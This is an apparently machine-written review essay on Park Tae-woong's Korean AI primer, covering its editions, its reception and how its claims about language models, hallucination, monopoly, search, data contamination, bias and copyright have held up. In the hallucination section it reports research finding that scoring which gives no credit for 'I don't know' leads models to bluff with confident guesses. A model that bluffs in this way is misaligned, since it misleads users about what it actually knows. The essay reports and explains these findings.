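# Park Tae-woong's "박태웅의 AI 강의" (AI Lectures, 2023): its arguments, its reception and how its claims have held up

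## The book, its author and its reception in Korea

*박태웅의 AI 강의* (*Park Tae-woong's AI Lectures*) is a popular introduction to artificial intelligence by the Korean writer Park Tae-woong. Hanbit Biz published it in 2023 and has since released two new editions, with 2025 and 2026 in their titles. Park explains in plain language how programs like ChatGPT work. Much of the book discusses the harm they may do, who controls them and how South Korea should respond. Park calls for public debate, regulation and public investment.

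His main subject is generative AI, software that learns patterns from large collections of examples and then produces text, images, sound or code. The most important kind in the book is the large language model, which learns from vast amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and can therefore answer questions and write. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, runs on a large language model.

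Hanbit Biz's publicity text, which appears in English as Librairie Coréenne's *Park Tae-woong's AI Lecture 2025*, describes 2023 as the year of an AI shock, when books about GPT filled Korean shops and new ones arrived almost daily, including introductions to ChatGPT and books with ChatGPT as a co-author. Three years later, the journalist Kim Ik-hyun (김익현, 2026) still described near-daily arrivals and dazzling advertising copy in *AI 폭주시대, 인간은 어떻게 중심을 잡아야 할까* (roughly, "In the age of runaway AI, how should humans keep their balance?"), a notice of the newest edition for the technology news site ZDNet Korea.

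Park is known in this group as an explainer. Hanbit Biz bills him as the "IT sage", and Kim gives him a similar title, with AI in place of IT. According to Kim, Park reads the main Korean and foreign reports and papers himself. The book is therefore one well-read man's interpretation of other people's research. Each edition can only be as good as his sources and judgement were when it went to press, and in this field it dates quickly.

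Park had also written a book about the state of Korea, *눈 떠보니 선진국* (roughly, "We opened our eyes and we were an advanced country"). He plays on that title in the last lecture of the AI book, where he worries that Koreans may open their eyes again and find that they have slipped back.

The publisher, Hanbit Biz, aims the book at people who keep meeting words such as "parameter", "token" and "transformer" and want them explained. It says that teenagers can follow the book, and sums up the book's purpose as "AI literacy", which it takes to include an awareness of biased data, lost privacy and widening inequality, and of why somebody has to keep the technology under control. The publicity also recommends the book to readers who want to seize the future before others do. This is an odd addition to the literacy pitch, which suits the contents much better.

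### Six lectures

Park divides the 2025 edition into six lectures. He begins with the idea from media theory that the medium is the message, using the example that television is more than a radio with a screen, and then describes six trends that he expects to change work and daily life. In the second lecture he explains language models from the basics. He starts with Monte Carlo methods, which estimate an answer by random sampling, and with how a program learns to recognize a picture of a cat. He ends with ChatGPT's tendency to state falsehoods and the arrival of its successor, GPT-4.

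The third lecture discusses whether such a program can become smarter than people, and whether it makes sense to call it intelligent at all. Park then turns to the industry, with sections on open-source models, efforts to make models smaller, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) and monopoly.

From there, the book is mostly about problems with AI. Park's fourth lecture covers OpenAI's secrecy, Microsoft's dismissal of an AI ethics team, the warnings of the American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, the decline of web search, contaminated data, discrimination and copyright. The fifth describes attempts to set rules, from the Asilomar principles, which AI researchers drew up at a conference in California, to a Vatican appeal and the European Union's AI law. It ends with the beliefs of the people who run the leading companies, whom Park calls an "unelected super elite". The sixth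 lecture is about Korea and uses Canada's government and a national programme of shared AI research resources as comparisons.

The page numbers given with published extracts show roughly how long the later lectures are. A passage on OpenAI's secrecy, from the fourth lecture, is on page 239. The Substack writer recur (2025), in *박태웅의 AI 강의 2025*, places the German system of public consultation, the opening subject of the fifth lecture, on page 273. Park is still discussing the super elite on page 363. The fifth lecture therefore takes up about ninety pages, and the last three lectures together take up at least 180 of the book's 420.

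That seems unusual for a primer, judging by its best-documented rival, *비전공자도 이해할 수 있는 AI 지식*. The electronic library of the Korea Research Institute of Bioscience and Biotechnology lists its author as Park Sang-gil, who has an engineering background. According to his publisher's text, in Librairie Coréenne's *AI knowledge that even non-specialists can understand*, he built a chatbot at Kakao and a search engine at Daum, two Korean internet companies, and led an AI team at Hyundai Motor. His book opens with a history, then covers eight uses of AI, one per chapter: the Go program AlphaGo, self-driving cars, search, smart speakers, translation, chatbots, navigation and recommendations. It uses more than 300 drawings instead of formulas.

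His table of contents includes social questions, with a section on whom a self-driving car should sacrifice and another on why the Korean chatbot Iruda closed after two weeks, but it has no chapter on law or on what the government should do. The publisher's blurb in the institute's catalogue describes the fear that AI will drive people out of their jobs as an early worry that is giving way to hope, since people will use AI as a tool to work better. Park Tae-woong's tone is much less relaxed. Korean readers would buy Park's book to learn who answers for a language model's mistakes, and the other to learn how a navigation app finds the fastest route.

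### What changed between editions

The 2025 edition came out on 30 September 2024. Its publisher, Hanbit Biz, says it is more than twice as thick as the first edition and adds newer trends, more technical detail, the intellectual background of the industry's leaders, and a broader treatment of ethics, risk and regulation.

New products gave Park a reason to revise the book, and he remarks that a month in this field can feel like several years. Between the two editions, OpenAI released GPT-4o, which handles sound and images as well as text. Microsoft and Apple announced AI features for their own devices, and Meta published Llama 3.1, a model that anyone could download. Meta dated that release 23 July 2024, and the revised edition, which describes it, was on sale ten weeks later.

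A passage on Llama 3.1 cannot come from 2023. Other parts look older, such as Park's discussions of Microsoft's dismissal of its ethics team and of the open letter in which Elon Musk, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others called for a halt to large AI experiments. Both were news in March 2023, but he could have written about them at any time afterwards. Apart from the few passages that can be dated by their content, it is uncertain what was in the first edition, and it would be unfair to credit or blame Park for writing in 2023 what he may have added a year later.

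The third edition followed in March 2026. Kim was surprised to see it after only one year, given how Park works, though the gap was about eighteen months. Park opens by going back to the six trends of the previous edition and asking whether each has come true, such as whether AI has taken the place of an operating system or whether humanoid robots have started working in factories. He answers with cases and data, then adds trends that had appeared in the meantime. Few technology writers return to their forecasts in print, and fewer do it in the opening pages. Park did, however, choose both the questions and the evidence for this self-assessment.

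He also returns to the people who run OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, and to the danger he sees in a few of them deciding the future for everyone. The Korean material struck Kim most. Park covers the state-backed project to build Korean foundation models (the large general-purpose models that other products run on), an alliance of Korean companies and institutions working on humanoid robots, and the link between regional finance and "AX", the Korean shorthand for bringing AI into existing industries. He argues that government procurement and the school curriculum are at odds with the technology, and proposes alternatives.

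By then these subjects were close to the centre of national policy. The National AI Strategy Committee's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), the government's AI action plan for 2026 to 2028, appeared a month before the book. Its twelve strategic areas include the supply of Korean AI models and the use of AI in industry, the public sector and the regions. In 2024 Park was asking how Korea would respond to AI. By 2026 he had an official response to examine, which makes the third edition more topical but will probably also make it date sooner.

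### Sales, prizes and reviews

The book has evidently done well, but it is hard to say how well. Hanbit Biz calls the first edition a bestseller and says that readers overwhelmingly chose it over its competitors. It also cites a place on a 2023 list of recommended books for young people and a 2024 readers' vote for the best book on artificial intelligence. These claims appear in the publisher's promotional text for the next edition. Hanbit Biz does not name who compiled the list or organised the vote, and it gives no number of voters, print run or dated bookshop chart position. Kim writes that the series has been much loved since 2023, but also gives no figure.

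Park Sang-gil's primer, first published in 2022 before ChatGPT's release, offers a sales comparison. Its publisher later marked the sale of 100,000 copies, by its own count, with a revised edition updated to 2024. If Park Tae-woong's book had sold as many by September 2024, Hanbit Biz would presumably have published the figure in its publicity, so the first edition probably sold fewer. The second and third editions are better evidence of demand, since publishers do not usually pay for new editions of books that do not sell.

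The press coverage is friendly but slight. ZDNet Korea announced the 2025 edition on 7 October 2024, a week after publication, and ran Kim's piece on the 2026 edition on 30 March 2026. Kim, who heads the site's media research institute, praises Park for writing clearly, for having read the papers, and for taking up problems that Korean readers actually face, which Kim finds rare in other books on the subject. But the piece is a new-book notice, meant to tell readers what has come out, and Kim neither criticizes the book nor checks Park's claims.

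The criticism comes from recur, who read the 2025 edition over two days in March 2025 and gave it three stars out of five. The written review is more favorable than the rating. In it, recur recommends the book as a first introduction and admires its concern for society and its policy suggestions, of a kind other AI books hardly ever offer. A single sentence contains both objections, that some readers may find the book too thick and that its suggestions could be more specific. Immediately afterward, recur calls the book essential reading for AI literacy, which is the publisher's own phrase.

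recur's notes on particular pages are more revealing than the rating. There are three. One is on Park's remark that mass media brought the masses into being. The next, on the page about public consultation, sets off some grumbling about senior officials and elected politicians of poor quality. The last concerns the "Brussels effect", the tendency of European Union rules to become the standard elsewhere, and recur doubts that it would have come about without a system of public debate. None of the three is about how a language model works. recur also admits to feeling more worry than hope about AI, and wonders whether age is the reason. If other readers are at all like this one (a single reader proves little), what they take away from Park's primer is the politics.

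No known review of any of the three editions is by an AI researcher, an economist or a lawyer. The praise for Park's accuracy comes from his publisher and a journalist, and the one reader who found fault criticised the book's length and detail, not its facts. Park's explanation of the technology, his forecasts and his account of foreign law have reached a wide Korean public, but the published reviews don't show that any specialist has checked them.

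## How the book explains language models, and whether the explanation holds

In the 2025 edition, Park begins his explanation of ChatGPT with the Monte Carlo method, which estimates quantities by random sampling. To take an example that is not from the book, suppose a computer scatters 1,000 random points over a square with sides of length 1, and 785 of them land inside a quarter circle of radius 1 centered on one corner. The quarter circle has an area of π/4, so π is about 4 × 0.785, or 3.14. An estimate this close is lucky, since 1,000 points typically give an error of about 0.05. Cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many points.

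Estimating π from random points is a good way to get readers used to a machine that reaches useful answers by chance. But the programmer supplies the test of whether a point is inside the circle, the program learns nothing, and its estimate gets closer to π as the number of points grows. ChatGPT also draws at random when it chooses words. Asking it the same question a thousand times shows which answer it gives most often, but that answer may be wrong.

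Park then introduces learning through the example of finding a cat in a picture. A program receives thousands of pictures that people have labelled "cat" or "not cat". It predicts the label for each picture and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, when the prediction is poor. After enough corrections it can recognise a cat that wasn't in those pictures, although nobody has described features such as whiskers to it. That is presumably why Park turns next to hidden patterns.

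The comparison does not hold for labels. In a 2024 lecture at MIT, Ramakrishnan reminded students that somebody had to label each image, whereas a program can hide words in a text and learn to restore them, with the hidden words serving as the answers. The GPT models learn to predict the next word. They can therefore learn from enormous amounts of text, but nobody marks the sentences as true or false.

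Park recognized this in 2023. In a passage from the first edition, which appears in Asia Business Daily's *An AI Lecture That Couldn't Be Easier*, he writes that ChatGPT looks for the most plausible next word and that its training did not teach it to tell truth from falsehood. A user who asks about Mozart's cello concertos may get a list of five, with numbers from the Köchel catalogue of his works, although Mozart left no cello concertos. The example also shows what is wrong with talk of hidden patterns. A model can imitate the pattern of Köchel numbers, but skill with patterns doesn't establish whether a particular concerto exists.

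### Tokens, transformers and human ratings

Park writes "word" for simplicity, but the actual unit is the token, which is a word or part of a word. In *ChatGPT*, a set of college teaching slides, Scott (2023) describes the task much as Park does and adds that a language model is a probability distribution. For example, "sun" is likely to follow "it's my day in the" but unlikely to follow "would you like to purchase the".

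The transformer is the type of network that computes these probabilities. Its main device, attention, lets the model weigh all the earlier tokens in its context window when it predicts the next one. Older models could not do this, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a small example. The standard models of the 1980s and 1990s used only the previous two words. To continue "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", which does not indicate whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If half the sentences begin with "She" and half with "He", it will be wrong at least half the time.

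Park's account leaves out the last step, where chance comes in. In a second example of this reference's own, a model has to continue the sentence "The capital of Australia is". It gives Canberra a score of 2, Sydney 1 and Melbourne 0. The softmax formula turns each score $z_i$ into a probability:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $e^2$ is about 7.39, $e^1$ is about 2.72 and $e^0$ is exactly 1, for a total of 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program then picks one of the three at random with those probabilities, so about one time in four it writes Sydney, in a sentence as fluent as the correct one. The next prediction builds on Sydney, and the model may go on to describe a parliament beside the harbour.

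Always choosing the highest-scoring word would fix this error, because that word is Canberra. It would not help with an obscure fact for which the highest-scoring word is wrong.

Park made bolder claims about size. In the 2023 edition, he says that a model improves with more computing power, data and parameters, especially when all three grow together, and that differences in design matter much less. He gives ChatGPT's figures as 175 billion parameters, 10,000 A100 chips and five trillion documents. The last figure cannot be right, because it equals about 600 documents for every person alive; the error may be Park's or the translator's. His emphasis on size also soon became outdated. In the 2025 edition, according to the extracts at Librairie Coréenne, he reports that companies are releasing small models that rival their larger predecessors. He also rates Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters,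 as roughly equal to GPT-4, which he believes has about 1.8 trillion.

Next-token training alone produces a program that continues text. If a user types a question, the program may reply with more questions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes the program behave like an assistant. People compare answers and mark the better one, and a second model learns to predict their choices. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers get high scores from the second model.

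Park's remark about truth and falsehood therefore needs a qualification. Human raters tend to prefer true answers, at least when they can tell which are true, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that models repeat fewer conspiracy theories and common misconceptions after this stage. But it may also make a model's confidence less reliable. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts of GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities the model gave its answers matched how often they were right, but afterwards they matched less well.

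In the first edition Park also calls ChatGPT the first natural-language interface in history, arguing that people previously had to learn a programming language such as Java or Python to command a computer. The claim is too strong. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA held typed conversations in English in 1966, and iPhone owners have been talking to Siri since 2011. ChatGPT was new in the range of requests it could handle.

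### Can anyone eliminate hallucination?

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a language model that is false or has no basis in its sources. Park argues in the 2025 edition that hallucinations are becoming less common, and are noticeably rarer in GPT-4 Turbo than in the original ChatGPT, but that nobody can eliminate them from current language models. He compares the models' ability and this defect to two sides of a coin. recur took this to mean that hallucination is a fundamental limit of the technology.

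For a base model, one that has been through next-token training and nothing else, Kalai and colleagues come close to proving Park right. Their argument returns, in effect, to the cat picture. Suppose a program had to sort sentences into valid ones and errors, as the earlier program sorted pictures. A language model can do this job, since one can count a sentence as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. A model that hardly ever produced errors would therefore be a good sorter, and where no good sorter is possible, the model must produce errors. The authors find that its error rate is at least about twice the rate of mistakes in sorting. (Two correction terms are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that they match actual frequencies.)

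Birthdays are the clearest case. No pattern connects a person to a date, and there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears in many texts, but another person's may appear only once, in an obituary. If a fifth of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. This holds even if the training text contains no errors, though real text contains many.

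But Kalai and colleagues reject the general claim that hallucination is inevitable. They point out that anyone could build a system that answers from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would never hallucinate, but it would be useless for most of what people do with ChatGPT. They also cite theoretical work in which models that go beyond their training data must either produce some invalid statements or give up some of the range of what they can produce. Park's coin is therefore a fair image only for a model that never declines to answer.

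In his discussion of Mozart, Park likens ChatGPT to a person given to making things up, but he leaves out the possibility that a model could decline to answer. Kim Seoung Bum (김성범, 2025), a professor at Korea University, has a better comparison. When asked a question outside their field, some professors admit that they don't know, while a vain one assembles what he does know into a plausible answer. Kalai and colleagues explain why models so often resemble the vain professor. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a developer who wants high scores has an incentive to build a model that guesses.

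They propose telling the model in advance how many points a wrong answer loses. To encourage it to answer only when it is more than 90 per cent sure, a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses nine and "I don't know" scores zero. The model in the Canberra example, with a 0.67 chance of being right, would then average about minus 2.3 points by answering, so it should decline. Under ordinary marking it would average 0.67, so it should guess. Three of the four authors work at OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in hallucination being curable, but the arithmetic is easy to check.

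Even a model that always declined when unsure would make mistakes. If it answered only when it was at least 90 per cent confident, and its confidence was perfectly calibrated, as many as one answer in ten could still be false. A model that is confident of a falsehood will not decline. Park's claim is well supported if he means that a general-purpose model will never be free of error, but less so if he means that developers can do nothing about the bluffing.

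It is harder to say how much hallucination has declined since he wrote. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. Three systems, including ChatGPT, also got the title of his dissertation wrong. These anecdotes show that models still hallucinated in 2025, but not how often they did so then or in 2026.

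The theory cannot give a rate for ordinary falsehoods either, partly because theorists do not always use "hallucination" as Park does. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* grew out of a 2024 paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, and *Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier paper's framework has no notion of truth. It defines a fact as anything that belongs to the distribution of the training documents. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a correct proof of a new theorem.

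### Good at hard things, bad at easy ones

A section of Park's second lecture describes how ChatGPT does well at difficult things and badly at easy ones, and he returns to this in the third. There was good evidence for this pattern at the time, and some of it lasted. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered two or three. Other models did no better, with some answers as high as seven.

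A child can see from the letters that the answer is one. The model fails because it receives tokens instead, in this case D, EEP, SEE and K, and has to identify the letters in each. By 2025 there was a remedy. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, spells the word letter by letter and reliably gets the answer right.

Evidence from late 2026 shows a more ordinary unevenness. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) measures how the company's agents perform on its own research work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs checking on training runs and completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model.

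Most engineers would also find it easier to watch a training run than to write complex inference code. In this record the agents are worse at the harder job, the opposite of what Park's section title suggests. His broader point, that success at one task is a poor guide to success at another, holds up well. The claim that AI does well at hard tasks and badly at easy ones seems to apply more to the models he was writing about. OpenAI had reported in September that its agents were taking on more complex tasks and succeeding more often, while people still set the research priorities and judged the results.

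### Whether language models think

The third lecture also covers an argument from the months around GPT-4's release. Park begins with chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. Google researchers had shown in 2022 that models solved more arithmetic problems when the prompt included worked steps. In March 2023, a Microsoft team that had tested GPT-4 before its release went further and claimed to see "sparks" of artificial general intelligence, roughly a broad ability comparable to a person's.

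Park then presents the opposite view, that speaking and thinking are different. Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues had argued for it in January 2023. People who lose most of their language through brain damage can sometimes still do arithmetic and solve logical problems, so fluent language is poor evidence of reasoning. In the last heading of the sequence, Park calls GPT a completely different form of intelligence, which suggests he did not want to join either side.

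The fact that a program only predicts the next word does not mean it cannot be thinking, though many readers will have drawn that conclusion from Park's second lecture. The way a program delivers its output is weak evidence of what it has to work out first. Kalai and colleagues remark that, statistically, the view of language models as autocomplete is no more significant than the fact that people also speak one word at a time.

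By November 2026 there was a much harder test than any available to Park. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, "working with Claude" (quoted in Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). He released his proof as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the definitions and earlier results.

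The proof is correct. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code within a day, two separate tools confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Rubinstein reports that he checked all 175,187 files himself without error.

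This changes the argument about hallucination as well as the one about thinking. Claude could make any number of mistakes while searching, because Lean would reject a false step. Where such a checker exists, people can get reliable results from an unreliable model, and the two things Park calls sides of a coin can be separated. No such checker exists for the Mozart catalogue, or for most of what people ask a chatbot.

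The sceptics' claim that language models merely recombine phrases is now very hard to defend. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists a post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson titled "The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis", a joke about an old name for these models. But Torres also describes months of repeated work by Claude under expert guidance. In MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says that he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might combine, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is excellent evidence of what a model can contribute to reasoning at the highest level, but weaker evidence of what it would do without a mathematician who knows where to look.

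Park's remark about a different form of intelligence has held up better than either camp's slogan. Alpöge did not publish an ordinary paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein has been writing a guide for human readers, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The 22 November version is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright.

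## What the book says AI will do to society and the economy

Park expects a handful of companies to control AI because leading models cost so much to build. He calls AI a natural monopoly, a market that tends towards one or a few suppliers because entry has very high fixed costs. As recur understood the 2025 edition, monopoly follows naturally because models take ever more resources to build.

If training costs $F$ and serving one customer costs $c$, the average cost of serving $q$ customers is $F/q + c$. If training costs $1 billion, a company with 100 million customers has to recover $10 from each, while a newcomer with five million has to recover $200 and cannot match the price. But the advantage shrinks as the market grows. A company with 200 million customers has to recover only $5 less from each than one with 100 million, so a very large market has room for several suppliers. That is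 closer to what has happened, with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all selling models that are among the most capable or close to them.

Park's figures are less reliable than his argument. In the extracts at Librairie Coréenne, he puts the cost of training ChatGPT at 3.7 trillion won, about $2.7 billion at the time. Stanford University's AI Index estimated that the computing for the more advanced GPT-4 cost $78 million, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said only that the model cost more than $100 million. Perhaps Park's figure includes data centres or running costs. His claim that training Llama 3.1 used as much electricity as thousands of households holds up better. Meta trained the model on 16,000 H100 chips, which at 700 watts each draw 11 megawatts. The chips alone therefore used enough electricity for more than 25,000 homes, assuming 300 kilowatt-hours a month each, so Park,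 if anything, understated the comparison.

### Open models against monopoly

Park's third lecture contains the best objection to his own monopoly argument. He praises the open-source habit of sharing code, which means that once somebody has written a program to draw a chart, nobody else has to. He includes Meta's Llama models in this, though "open-weight" is a more accurate term for them, because Meta published the trained parameters without the training data, and its licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission. Still, anyone with enough hardware can run such a model and compete with companies that sell closed ones.

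Open-weight models have kept up better than Park's argument would suggest. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculates from benchmark scores that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, is about six months behind. A customer who can wait three months has little reason to pay a monopolist's price. The comparison leaves out models that companies have not released.

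Whoever pays to train each new open model can decide to stop giving it away. Cho Byeo-ri (조벼리, 2026), in *과기정통부 "AI 인프라·모델·활용 경쟁력 강화로 3강 도약"*, reports a Korean official's remark that even China, long a backer of open weights, has been moving towards export controls on its top models. If China imposes those controls, the three-month gap could widen quickly for everyone else.

Park's chapters on monopoly and on small models seem to contradict each other, but both can be right because catching up costs much less than leading. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. Ben Cottier and colleagues (2024) found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of the largest training runs had multiplied by 2.4 each year since 2016. A few companies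 will probably lead, with many others close behind.

Park also complains that OpenAI has become closed. Since GPT-4, he writes, it has not disclosed the size of its models, the hardware, the data or the training method, and has only let customers send requests to the models. He finds this strange in a company whose chief executive once said that no single company should own such a technology. Park's description was accurate when he wrote it and needs only a small correction now. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019, but it kept the training data secret and its best models remained closed.

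*AI시민포럼 공식 출범* (Lee Na-yeon, 이나연, 2026) reports the launch on 22 October of an AI Citizens' Forum in Korea that shares this worry. The forum plans to watch for monopoly over the key resources of AI and to propose policies that spread the gains.

### Search and the disappearance of the original

Until ChatGPT, AI had mostly strengthened companies that were already dominant. Hong Dae-sik (홍대식, 2023), a law professor at Sogang University, told a seminar in May 2023 that AI had improved search engines and video services without seeming to threaten the platforms that ran them. A chatbot that answers questions directly threatens search engines, and Park thinks it also threatens the people whose pages they find, because readers take the answer and no longer visit the source.

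Judith Donath and Bruce Schneier take this argument further in their essay *It's the End of the Web as We Know It* (2024), arguing that AI threatens the whole system that lets writers and artists reach an audience. In *The Economics of Search Turned Upside Down by AI*, Asia Business Daily describes the same change as the end of a "click economy", with a $200 billion search advertising market at stake.

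The best measurement of how AI summaries affect readers' clicks comes from the Pew Research Center. In *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025), Athena Chapekis and Anna Lieb followed the browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025. People clicked an ordinary link on 8 per cent of visits to results pages with an AI summary, against 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source inside the summary on 1 per cent of visits to pages that had one. The study was observational, and some of the gap would probably exist without AI, because Google tends to show summaries for questions that a single sentence may answer.

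Publishers' own traffic data also supports this. Nic Newman's *Journalism, Media, and Technology Trends and Predictions 2026*, from the Reuters Institute at Oxford, includes figures from the analytics company Chartbeat showing that Google searches sent about a third fewer visitors to more than 2,500 sites in November 2025 than a year earlier. Google had said in August that total clicks from search were roughly stable, but it published no numbers. Both claims could be true if clicks shifted from publishers to other kinds of site.

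Park's heading is largely right about visits, but search itself has not ended. Communications of the ACM's *Answer Engines Redefine Search* still puts Google's market share at about 90 per cent. In *The Future of Search*, Donald MacKenzie (2025) finds that even an obscure query will quite likely produce a useful link below the advertisements and the AI Overview, though he considers Google's future far from certain. These figures are mostly Western, and Korea may differ because many Koreans read the news inside the portal Naver, and their publishers lost direct contact with readers long before ChatGPT.

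There is some evidence that original work disappears too. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs studied Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity there had fallen by 25 per cent relative to similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and to mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then of little help. Good questions declined along with trivial ones. The site's public answers had been training material for language models.

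AI search also changes who is responsible for the answers. According to the Software Policy & Research Institute's summary of *AI 검색의 법률문제* (2024), an article on the law of AI search, people could trust traditional results because the search company passed on other people's pages without editing them. This understates the search company's role, since ranking pages is a form of editing. But a company that writes the answer itself can hardly blame a third party when the answer is false.

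### Contaminated data

Park next warns that contaminated data produce contaminated results, for example when models learn from the output of earlier models. Suppose a word makes up one in every 1,000 words of human writing, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes a text of 1,000 words. The chance that the word never appears is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37 per cent. If the word is missing, a second model that learns only from that text will never use it, and neither will its successors, so rare things disappear first.

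Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a dataset of the same size, then trained the next copy on that dataset, and so on. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next word, so lower is better. Training on the real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. In later generations, trained without real articles, it was 20 to 28 points worse. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. When the researchers kept a tenth of the original articles in each round, the damage was minor.

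Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that nobody throws away the old internet each time a new model comes out. They trained small models on children's stories. When each generation's output replaced the earlier data, the models got worse, but when it was added to them, they did not. For a simple linear model they also proved why. With replacement, the error after $n$ generations grows in proportion to $n$. With accumulation, each new batch is a smaller share of the total, and the error grows only as

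$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{i^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

so it never reaches twice its starting value, however long the process runs.

The reply better describes what developers do. They keep human text, filter what models generate and, in mathematics or programming, can check the answers before training on them. Microsoft trained its Phi-4 model in 2024 largely on generated text, with good results. Park's warning that AI would poison itself holds for careless training, but as a forecast it has so far failed. More generated text on the web does make filtering harder, though.

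Park also warns that a model trained on records of discrimination will discriminate, a claim with stronger support. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan gave language models CVs that differed only in the applicant's name. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85 per cent of tests and names associated with black people in 9 per cent.

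The bias does not always run in the same direction, however. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested newer chat models and added realistic details about the employer. With those details, the models favoured black and female applicants, with interview rates differing by as much as 12 per cent. Copying old records cannot explain this result, but later training may have overcorrected. An employer who tests only for bias against black or female applicants would miss it.

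Job applicants seldom know that AI has been used to screen their CVs. In the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 2)*, Jang Yeo-kyung, who directs Korea's Institute for Digital Rights, warns that people enjoy chatbots while overlooking the AI systems used in hiring, welfare and finance. Her warning suggests a weakness in Park's approach, since readers who learn about AI through ChatGPT will mostly look for problems there.

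### Copyright and the right to be forgotten

Park ends the fourth lecture by discussing violations of intellectual property and of the right to be forgotten. The largest copyright case so far partly supports his complaint. In June 2025 the American judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books, because the use was transformative, but had no right to build a library from more than seven million pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books. By this reasoning, a company that buys and scans a book owes the author nothing more. Other courts can rule differently, and in November 2025 a Munich court found that OpenAI had infringed copyright in song lyrics that its models could reproduce.

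Korean law is less settled. The Copyright Act has a general fair-use clause, which may or may not cover training. The broadcasters KBS, MBC and SBS sued Naver in January 2025 for training on their news reports. Later that year, the government's AI committee suggested that developers could use works first and pay afterwards, and creators' groups objected. In *생성형 AI 저작권과 이중구조 보상 모델*, Yeom Kyu-hyun (염규현, 2026) argues that a single payment is the wrong approach and proposes a second, tax-like charge based on what the AI produces. This would cover an author whose legally bought book helps a model compete with him for years, a case Alsup's ruling leaves out. But it would be hard to determine which authors should be paid for a given answer.

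Deleting personal information is a technical problem as well as a legal one. A search engine can remove a link, but a language model has no single entry for a person, because training spreads what the model learns across billions of parameters. The only sure way to remove something is to train the model again without it. An early Korean case involved the chatbot Iruda, which closed in January 2021, about three weeks after its launch. Its maker, Scatter Lab, had used 9.4 billion private KakaoTalk messages from about 600,000 people. The privacy regulator ordered it to pay 103.3 million won in penalties (less than 200 won per person) that year.

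In an interview with Kim Seong-i (김성이, 2026), *'영향받는 자'의 권리*, Jang asks for a right to know whether a developer has used one's data for training and a right to opt out. Opting out before training is much more practical than having one's data removed from a model afterwards, but it doesn't help people whose data has already been used.

### Marcus's concerns and Microsoft's ethics team

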